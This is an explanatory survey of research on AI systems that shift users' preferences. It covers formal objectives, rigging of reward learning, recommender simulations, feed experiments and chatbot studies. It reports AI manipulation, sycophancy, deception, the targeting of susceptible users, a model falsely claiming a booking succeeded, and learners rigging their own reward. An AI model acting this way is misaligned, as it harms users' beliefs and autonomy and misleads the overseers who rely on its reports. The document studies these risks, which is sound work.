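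Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each made with the outlook he has at the time. Over one step, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so influencing him becomes the higher-scoring choice. Over ten steps, they are 800 and 100.

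Three steps of conspiracy theories score −300 by Bob's original preferences and 300 by his later ones. No policy is best by both, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist for ten steps, he might have reason to rate the first push more harshly, at −1,000. But the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings until the sum favored him again, and neither would have a reason to stop making his ratings more extreme.

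Adding up the ratings also assumes that they are all on one scale, a problem Harsanyi faced when comparing different people. Suppose someone rates inaction 5 and influence 0 under her first outlook, and 25 and 20 under her second. Over three steps, the system can score 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 by influencing her twice and then stopping, compared with 15 for doing nothing. It changes her even though she prefers inaction under both outlooks, because she rates both options higher under the second.

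### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

If the system instead scores every step by Bob's original outlook, it doesn't try to change him. But the result depends on when the system starts. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the first step, the system will keep showing him conspiracy material, and if he changes his mind by chance, it will change his mind back. This is lock-in, in which the system holds a person to the preferences he had at one moment. Asking Bob again every year might not help, since by then he would ask for more of the same.

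Carroll and colleagues give another example from a cooperative cooking game. A player at first enjoys only delivering soups, but doing any task makes him enjoy it more. A robot partner that maximizes his initial preferences would stop him from putting an onion in the pot, even when the onion would earn the team more points, because he might start to enjoy adding onions. A partner that maximizes his ratings at each moment would block the plates until he started adding onions, because each soup takes three onions and only one plate, so he would have more to enjoy if he liked onions.

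Scoring outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also lead an AI assistant to change those preferences. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it and rate every step at −10. Suppose he initially rates each of those steps at 10. Ten steps of encouragement then total 100 by his initial preferences, so the assistant encourages him. The total is 10 − 90 = −80 by the preferences he actually has at each step, because he still has his initial preferences at the first step but not at the other nine.

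The machine changes Derek's preferences because the only way to get him what he first wanted involves his coming to dislike it. This is surprising because the objective ignores his later preferences, which seems to leave no reason to change them. The plan would be the same even if his later misery were a hundred times worse. Hibbard's proposal to have models of today's people rate the future has the same weakness if those models rate it as Derek does.

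### Eight objectives

In the table, r(t, θ) is the number of points that outlook θ gives to step t. θₜ is the person's actual outlook at step t, and θ_H is her outlook at the end. nₜ is the outlook she would have had at step t if the system had not acted. The system maximizes the expected value of each sum.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(t, θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should rate it | Converts Bob once the horizon is three steps |
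| Final | Σ r(t, θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial | Σ r(t, θ₀) | The system gets no credit for later preferences | Locks people in, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural-shift | Σ r(t, nₜ) | People can still develop as they would have anyway | Makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained | Σ r(t, θₜ), using only policies that don't influence her | Rules out influence completely | Often leaves only inaction, and rules out helpful influence |
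| Myopic | r(t, θₜ) for the current step only | Changing her brings no future gain | Can still influence her, and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged | Σ r(t, θ*) for one chosen outlook θ* | Some outlooks are better guides than others | Somebody has to choose θ* |
| Agreement | A total at least as high as inaction's by every reachable outlook, and not improvable for one without loss to another | No version of her loses | Often permits only inaction |

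Carroll and colleagues compare these objectives with current practice. Training a recommender system by reinforcement learning on clicks comes close to the real-time objective. Training a chatbot on human comparisons of finished answers resembles the final objective, because the raters judge in hindsight. These comparisons are rough, partly because they assume that the system can tell which outlook it is dealing with. If it can't, training mixes ratings from many people in different moods, and the system in effect maximizes a privileged outlook that nobody chose. Proposals to follow what people would want if they were better informed also use a privileged outlook, but one chosen deliberately.

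No formula in the table is right in every case, as a second example shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's ratings are the same. Many people think the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no objective based only on the ratings can produce both results. Designers could favor Bob's original outlook and Diana's energized one, but only by using their knowledge of what the ratings are about and their own views on exercise and conspiracy theories.

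Fuller ratings might reveal the difference, but someone would have to know which further facts to ask about. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could know this for a social media feed, which touches on hobbies, politics and much else.

### When every outlook has a veto

The agreement objective, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, comes closest to avoiding such judgments. It allows the system to change someone if, from every outlook she could reach under any policy, she would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in, but would rate staying undecided as worst from every possible outlook. The system may therefore argue for either career.

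This test rules out helping Diana, because by her tired outlook every nudge loses 110 points compared with being left alone, so any policy that nudges her scores below inaction. The same calculation protects Bob. Inaction always passes the test, because it can't score below itself, so it is the only policy left whenever some outlook ranks all the others below it.

The veto also extends to outlooks that the person will probably never have. Suppose a health assistant is persuasive enough to turn a patient against all medicine. That outlook is then reachable, and by its standards the assistant would be wrong to remind her to take her pills. So a system with more ways to change people may be allowed to do less. Kanwal and Tran call the rule so conservative that it would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but add that if nothing a system could do is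 unambiguously good, its designers might ask whether to build it at all.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob's case suggests that influence pays when a system looks far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for the real-time objective. Their theorem covers a person with two possible outlooks, in a world with finitely many states and no chance events, where the change from the first outlook to the second is irreversible. Let A be the highest average reward per step that the system can earn in the long run without changing her. Let B be the average that some policy can earn after changing her, as rated by her new outlook. Then

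B > A ⇒ there is an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

This is because changing her brings a loss, C, only once, while the gain, B − A, comes at every step. Influence therefore gives a higher total after roughly C / (B − A) steps. Bob's change is reversible, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, but the calculation is the same. For him, B is 100, A is 10, and C is 200 because the first step brings −100 instead of 100. 200 / 90 is about 2.2, so influence gives a higher total from the third step.

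A short planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people, but not all. A system that looks ahead only one step can't carry out a twenty-step plan, and it gains nothing from making people easier to please later. But it still has an incentive to use influence that works immediately. Misleading headlines, for example, get more clicks at first but later leave readers disillusioned with the site. A one-step system will use them, while a system that looks further ahead will account for the later loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon may also create an incentive to get people addicted, which takes time but keeps them coming back.

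There isn't always a safe horizon in between, either. In one artificial example, changing someone earns a reward of 1 at every step, while leaving her alone earns 0.5 at first and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence therefore earns more in total at every odd horizon and less at every even one.

Engineers may also misjudge how far ahead their system plans. Suppose a video site predicts how long a viewer will stay after each possible recommendation and shows the video with the highest prediction. Choosing one video at a time makes the site seem short-sighted, but how long she stays also depends on what it shows her afterward. If engineers keep retraining the predictor on data from the latest version, each round estimates how well the current policy performs and then improves on it. Reinforcement learning finds long-term plans in the same way, and with accurate enough predictions the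 site would end up with the plan that reinforcement learning would find. Carroll and colleagues note that real sites are more complicated than this example.

### Ignoring gains that come through people's preferences

Another approach keeps the long horizon but stops the system from profiting by changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from what they call delicate parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example. They draw arrows from causes to effects, and show that a system can have a reason to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Their path-specific objective cuts the chain. It scores an action as if the delicate part took the values it would have had under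 a default action:

score of action a = U(a, Z_default)

where U is the total reward and Z the delicate part.

Suppose a viewer would watch 5 hours of documentaries a week, or 4 hours of short clips. But after a week of clips, she would like them more and watch 9 hours a week. Over two weeks, she would watch 10 hours of documentaries or 13 hours of clips, so a site that maximizes viewing time shows clips. Under the path-specific objective, with documentaries as the default, the second week of clips counts as only 4 hours, because that is how much she would have watched if her tastes had not changed. Clips now total 8 hours, fewer than the 10 for documentaries, so the site shows documentaries.

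This removes the incentive to change her tastes, but they may change anyway. If she would watch 6 hours of clips a week with her present tastes, clips score 12 even under the new objective, so the site shows them and her tastes shift as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but withstands any amount of fumbling. Whether people's tastes and beliefs are stable in this sense is an empirical question, and they say that proving a system stable is an open problem.

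The objective also requires knowing what her tastes would have been. Beyond one step, experiments alone can't generally separate the effects that run through her tastes from the other effects, so engineers need a causal model they trust. Because the objective rates the future by the tastes she would have had anyway, it belongs with the natural-shift objective and would still make Derek a poet.

### Learning an objective while acting on it

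So far, the system has been given every outlook's rating of every step. In practice it would have to learn these ratings, and a system that learns its objective while pursuing it can gain by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent asked recommends. Banking is easier, so a child told to be a banker gets a reward of 10 and one told to be a doctor gets 1.

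If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right. The child still asks her and earns 9 points instead of 1, although asking the father would have been better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

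A process is unriggable if the learner's actions don't change the reward function it can expect to end up with. This would hold if each parent were equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice still determines the answer. A process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the learner's control determine the answer, as when the parents are certain to agree.

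Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be manipulated. For example, suppose a chess program plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. White's victory is the goal half the time either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program switches.

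A learner may also avoid finding out what people want. In a simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, both parents would say "doctor", and the program could predict this. But until it asked, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right. It therefore pursued the banker's money without asking, which scored 4.9 points by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct one.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to ask what the answer would have been without the learner. A machine told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. If we instead tell it to maximize what someone would have written had we never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. For an assistant, the envelope would contain what its user would have come to want without it. The assistant then can't gain by persuading her, but this remedy again needs the inaction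 baseline, and it gives no weight to anything she learns from the assistant. They also concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a serious drawback, because users will want to correct their assistants.

### Limits on influence and outdated assistants

Researchers writing in 2026 mostly accept that systems will influence people, and try to limit how. Kanwal and Tran separate a person's beliefs from her preferences, and the system's actions from the design of the interface. The system's objective is to improve her well-being within several limits. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, should avoid setting her immediate wants against her deeper values, and should keep her options open when its estimate of her preferences is uncertain. She should also endorse the result at the end.

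Some of these limits would be easy to get around if used alone. A system could reduce conflict between a woman's wants and her values by weakening the values, and final endorsement has the same flaw as the final objective in the table. A further limit, a budget for influence, is therefore important. At each step, the system measures how far her expected preferences are from what they would have been under a baseline policy. It must keep each distance below one ceiling and their sum below another.

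Because the budget adds up distances over time, a lasting change uses more of it than a passing one of the same size. If a music teacher's software moves a pupil's tastes by 0.1 and they stay there, it uses up a budget of 5 in fifty steps. A craze that moves them by 0.2 but ends after ten steps uses only 2. Designers could allow a larger budget for music lessons, but they would first have to decide that coming to love music is a good change. Kanwal and Tran agree that the framework can't determine which changes are improvements without such value judgments.

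Lock-in can also happen without any incentive. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal assistants work from a picture of their values that is always somewhat out of date. At each step, the assistant corrects a fraction λ of the gap between its picture and the user's current values. Meanwhile its advice pulls her back toward the picture with strength α, and experience pulls her toward the values that suit her circumstances with strength w. Ignoring chance and other people, if those circumstances move steadily by v per step, she ends up behind them by

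(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, someone without an assistant lags by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 raises the lag to 0.5, while one that learns ten times as fast (λ = 0.5) raises it only to 0.14. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues recommend assistants that adapt.

She may not notice the lag. In the model, people trust an assistant that matches their values, and the distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them settles at v / λ, however strongly the assistant pulls on her. A stronger pull therefore leaves her further behind without reducing her trust in it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

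The model assumes this pull rather than measuring it. It also assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, so someone who resists a bad trend gets the same low score as someone who has merely fallen behind.

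## What has been observed in recommender systems and chatbots

An objective can reward a system for changing what people want even if no system has yet learned to do so. A system might never learn this strategy in training, or people's preferences might be too hard to shift. If preferences do shift, the system may have shifted them by accident, for example by showing someone more of what they already clicked on until they lost interest in everything else. It is therefore important to separate findings about incentives in theory, behavior in simulation and changes in real people, because the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

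### Russell's claim about social media

Stuart Russell has claimed that deployed systems already change people's preferences on a large scale. zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes a passage on social media from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell argues that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks will not only find things a user likes but also "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because a site can more reliably get clicks from a predictable user. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes more cautiously that the effect may be contributing to polarization and extremism.

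zdgroff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this but doubted that current ones did. Making someone slightly more predictable would probably gain a site much less than showing him what he already liked. A commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation: extreme political content gets clicks now, so the algorithm shows it, and some viewers become more extreme as a result. Both explanations predict the same feed and the same viewers.

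The commenter also suggested an experiment that could tell them apart. Suppose a site will show a man ten videos, either all about cooking or all political rants. He always has a 10 percent chance of clicking on a cooking video. His chance of clicking on the first rant is only 6 percent, but seeing it raises his chance for each later one to 12 percent. Ten cooking videos get 1 click on average, and ten rants get 0.06 + 9 × 0.12 = 1.14. An algorithm that maximizes the chance of an immediate click shows him cooking videos. One that has learned to get more clicks by changing his preferences shows him rants, even though he is less likely to click on the first one.

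The test is whether training favored a behavior because of how it changed people. "Aiming" to change preferences can mean just that, so we don't have to decide whether an algorithm has intentions. An algorithm also has to plan ahead to make such a trade. Another commenter noted that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, so some real systems may plan ahead, but we can't infer from this which plans they learned.

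### A recommender in simulation

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison using simulated users, whose preferences they could observe directly. Each user's taste was represented as an angle, and most users started near 130 degrees. At every step, a user chose an item from a list, usually one close to her taste. Her taste then shifted toward one that would give her more reward from the content she expected to see, following Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes toward those angles.

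One recommender used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction, while a myopic one considered only the next choice. The table below shows how the content scored by three sets of preferences. The last column is for a recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained to score well by all three.

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, all three scores |
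|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got the most engagement by shifting users toward a single taste. The content had a slightly negative value when measured against users' initial preferences. Training on all three scores prevented most of the shift but reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

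Since a company would have only records of its users' past choices, Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer their preferences from such records. Using only this model, they trained another recommender on the three scores and got similar results. A company with such records could therefore try to predict how a new algorithm would change its users before releasing it.

The simulation shows that training can find the strategy Russell described when that strategy is available and increases reward, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setup where both were true. They wrote that the degree of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". Even the myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly, so a shift in users' tastes on a real site wouldn't prove that its algorithm had planned it.

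### Experiments with real feeds

Field experiments on feeds mostly measure political attitudes, which mix beliefs with preferences. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, using an imitation of YouTube's interface. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Russell is worried about what happens over years. The researchers also chose the slant of the recommendations, so the experiments couldn't show what an algorithm would learn to recommend.

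A longer experiment on a real platform did find a change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had used the chronological feed before, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party loyalties and hostility toward the other party did not measurably change.

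Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them once it was off. This may help explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. An algorithm may have influenced users for years before researchers turn it off, and users keep the habits they have formed.

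The people who switched to the algorithm came from the quarter of users who had been on the chronological feed, so others might react differently. It's also unclear from the experiment why X's algorithm promoted conservative posts. Those posts may have got more engagement from users with the opinions they already had, or the ranking may have favored them for some other reason. Switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the new opinions contributed to that.

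Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings, which did things like move constructive posts up or add news from reliable sources. Together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades, so the reduction was equal to about two and a half years of growth.

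People with the new rankings spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 0.32 more on X. If a site had to polarize its users to keep them, one would expect the new rankings to reduce time on X. The increase is evidence against the strongest version of Russell's account, though not against the possibility that a learning algorithm sometimes gains by making people more extreme. The extension worked only on desktop computers. Stray and colleagues also designed or selected the rankings to improve people's attitudes, so the experiment shows how feeds can affect people but not what ordinary feeds have learned to do.

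### Finding a taste or creating one

A long-lasting change in people's behavior may not reflect a new preference. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to get more sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

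Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The campaign made it show more, the users responded, and it kept recommending related videos afterward. On this explanation, the campaign changed the algorithm's estimate of the users' tastes without changing the tastes themselves.

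The campaign might instead have given some users a taste for celebrity videos. The experiment provides some evidence for the first explanation, since Luo and colleagues looked at how the effects varied with what users had seen before, but one can't tell from a click how long the user has had the desire behind it. On the reactive view, it matters whether users already had the taste, but an objective that counts clicks gives both cases the same score. Neither explanation implies that anyone was trying to keep people awake, and the platform had intended the opposite.

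Recommendations may also create a feedback loop in which a site shows people what they chose before, they choose from what it shows them, and their interests or opinions narrow. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reviews experiments on what people consume and finds conflicting results. Some experiments found that recommendations narrowed individual choices, including what people listen to. Others found that individuals explored more while demand as a whole became more concentrated. For example, suppose ten people each listen to five artists that none of the others listen to. If recommendations lead each of them to listen instead to eight artists from the same list of twenty, each person hears more artists, but the group as a whole hears at most twenty, down from fifty.

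In an experiment with more than 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat, Huang (2025) compared algorithmic recommendations with posts shared by friends. Friends exposed people to more novel content, but people engaged with novel content much more when the algorithm had selected it. This counts against the idea that algorithms always narrow what people pay attention to. However, the finding concerns engagement with content, and the range of articles someone reads can widen or narrow without changing her opinions or making them more extreme.

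### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot directly on user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In four settings, it talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on these ratings, then repeated the process with more users.

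| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Supporting a harmful habit the user wants to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | The user goes ahead and has a good experience at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
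| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

In the booking setting, the user can't see what the assistant did, as in Lang and colleagues' installation log example. The harmful behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned them too.

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy-like setting so that only 2 percent of the simulated users did. The model learned to encourage the habit in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. Good advice for everyone would get a thumbs-up from 98 percent of users, while treating the two groups differently would get one from all of them. The model learned to target susceptible users based on clues in their backgrounds, even when the descriptions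 didn't call them gullible.

Such a model is hard to detect with ordinary tests because it behaves well with 98 percent of people. Its scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no worse after this training than before.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behavior to the training data improved the model's test scores but had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when the safe examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, though, this stopped the lying but left the model discouraging bookings with tactics that are harder for a filter to recognize as harmful, such as asking people whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

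In this experiment, training clearly favored deception and flattery because they earned approval, which is different from reshaping what people want. In most settings, the users' desires stayed fixed, and the model either went along with a bad desire or caused a false belief. The advice setting came closest to reshaping desires, because the user was undecided and the model influenced what he did and how he later felt about it. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, because their simulation made harmful actions lead to good experiences.

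Williams and colleagues also mostly trained the model on conversations of one or two steps. Looking up to ten steps ahead made training unstable and did not produce noticeably more harmful behavior, so the results provide little evidence about slow changes of preference. The experiments also involved no real users. Williams and colleagues do cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. This is a much less dramatic form of the same problem.

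### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the update partly on real users' ratings and finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

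OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which rate answers on qualities such as correctness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes that had looked beneficial separately had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

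The tests before release had mostly looked good. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, and their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it suggested that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

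The episode shows that real users can favor a model that its own developer soon judges bad for them. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Its account also contains no evidence that users' preferences changed, which would have been hard to detect in a few days. The simplest explanation is that many people already liked agreement, and training gave them more of it. This resembles the commenter's explanation of why social media sites show extreme content.

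### What people approve of in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Without changing what she wants, an AI could lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. It could also change what she wants by pressuring her into ranking economic needs above nature.

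A conversation rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They used Claude models to rate conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Severe risks to value judgments and to actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

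They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They found no cases of distorted value judgments. But this is weak evidence that there were none, because the method depends largely on people expressing regret, and someone whose values had changed completely would have nothing to regret.

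Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing sycophantically, and it rarely invented things outright. Typically, a user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built further claims on the answer. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rose, especially around June 2025. A shift toward riskier topics explains only part of the rise. The cause could be new models, more trusting users or a change in who leaves ratings, but the data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

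Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general. They also did so more often when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, as we would expect if people rate how satisfied they feel rather than whether they got what they wanted. They gave a thumbs-up less often than average when they seemed to have acted against their own values.

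Training on these ratings might therefore make a model more disempowering, but companies don't train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. The number of answers it picked from had little effect on how likely the chosen one was to be disempowering. So this reward model didn't push Claude toward such answers or reliably push it away from them.

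The ratings come from people who chose to leave them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Some may have wanted to hand over a decision, which Sharma and colleagues don't regard as bad in itself. The study looks at each conversation separately, so it can't track a person's preferences over time, and it contains no evidence that Claude aimed to change them.

### Liking less and wanting more

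The most direct evidence that a chatbot can change what people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They ran two randomized trials. In one, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to a chatbot once and answered questions a month later.

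The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer, "relationship-seeking" versions joked, expressed feelings, talked about themselves and showed an interest in the user. Participants didn't choose their version, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the chatbots.

Kirk and colleagues measured "liking" by how engaging and likeable people found each conversation, on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots about 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to about 4 points, because engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the colder ones. If both trends continued, the difference would disappear after about eleven more sessions,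 though the trial didn't run that long.

"Wanting", by contrast, increased. One measure was how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, more steeply for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the trial. After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions also scored 5.8 points higher on their intention to seek companionship from AI, adjusting for their answers at the start. In the single-session trial, the difference was only 1.3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

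The averages combine different reactions. About 45 percent of people came to like and want the chatbot more, while 23 percent wanted it more but liked it less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more would show this pattern. If the conversations were also about personal and emotional matters instead of politics, they estimate one more for every 11 people.

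Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot did not detectably improve people's emotional health or social life. People felt slightly better right after talking to one, but this effect faded.

An intention to seek companionship is a preference, and here it changed because of the chatbot people happened to get. The change was modest, and the trial doesn't show whether it lasted or how many people acted on it. In the final week, 44 percent of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot. The odds of doing so were about twice those after a single session, but Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the longer or the single-session trial, so the longer exposure may not be the reason.

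The researchers set the chatbots' warmth themselves, so no system learned to create this desire. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, by almost 1 point a year on a 10-point scale. Companies may have made the newer models warmer on purpose, or training on ratings may have made them warmer.

Training on ratings could have this effect without any planning. People found the moderately warm version most engaging, and it also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future AI companionship. A developer who adjusted a chatbot's warmth only to make each conversation more engaging would therefore end up with the version that most changes what people want.

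## Excluding preferences that were formed by manipulation

In the chatbot trial, some people came to want companionship from AI because researchers had assigned them a warmer version. One repair is to leave desires like that out of the score. Each desire in the formula for W would get another factor, aᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the person formed the desire autonomously and 0 if somebody manipulated her into it:

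W = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ

An optimizer would then gain nothing by hypnotizing people into wanting whatever it can easily supply. But someone has to specify when a is 1, and philosophers disagree about the right test.

Four cases help compare their answers. Dietz's hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. An advertisement that makes no false claims gets a man to want running shoes by showing them on an athlete he admires. A school teaches a girl to love poetry from the age of six. An AI music tutor teaches a pupil who loves jazz, but each week it picks pieces slightly closer to the ones its owner can supply for free. After two years she prefers those pieces. She has enjoyed every lesson and noticed nothing. Most people would exclude the desire for the book and keep the love of poetry, but they would probably disagree about the shoes and the pupil's new taste.

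### Endorsing a desire

Harry Frankfurt judges whether a desire is a person's own by what she wants to want. As *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains his test, a desire is her own if she wants it to lead her to act and no still higher desire of hers opposes that wish. An addict's craving is therefore not his own if he hates it.

It isn't obvious what endorsing a desire means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that if it means only acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, an addict can endorse his craving. If it means approving of the desire, the test excludes too much, because a man's love of gossip is his own even if he thinks it is a fault.

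The test also works poorly for those who have no wishes about their own desires, whom Frankfurt called wantons. A hungry baby has never considered whether to want milk, so a would be 0 and the baby's hunger would not count.

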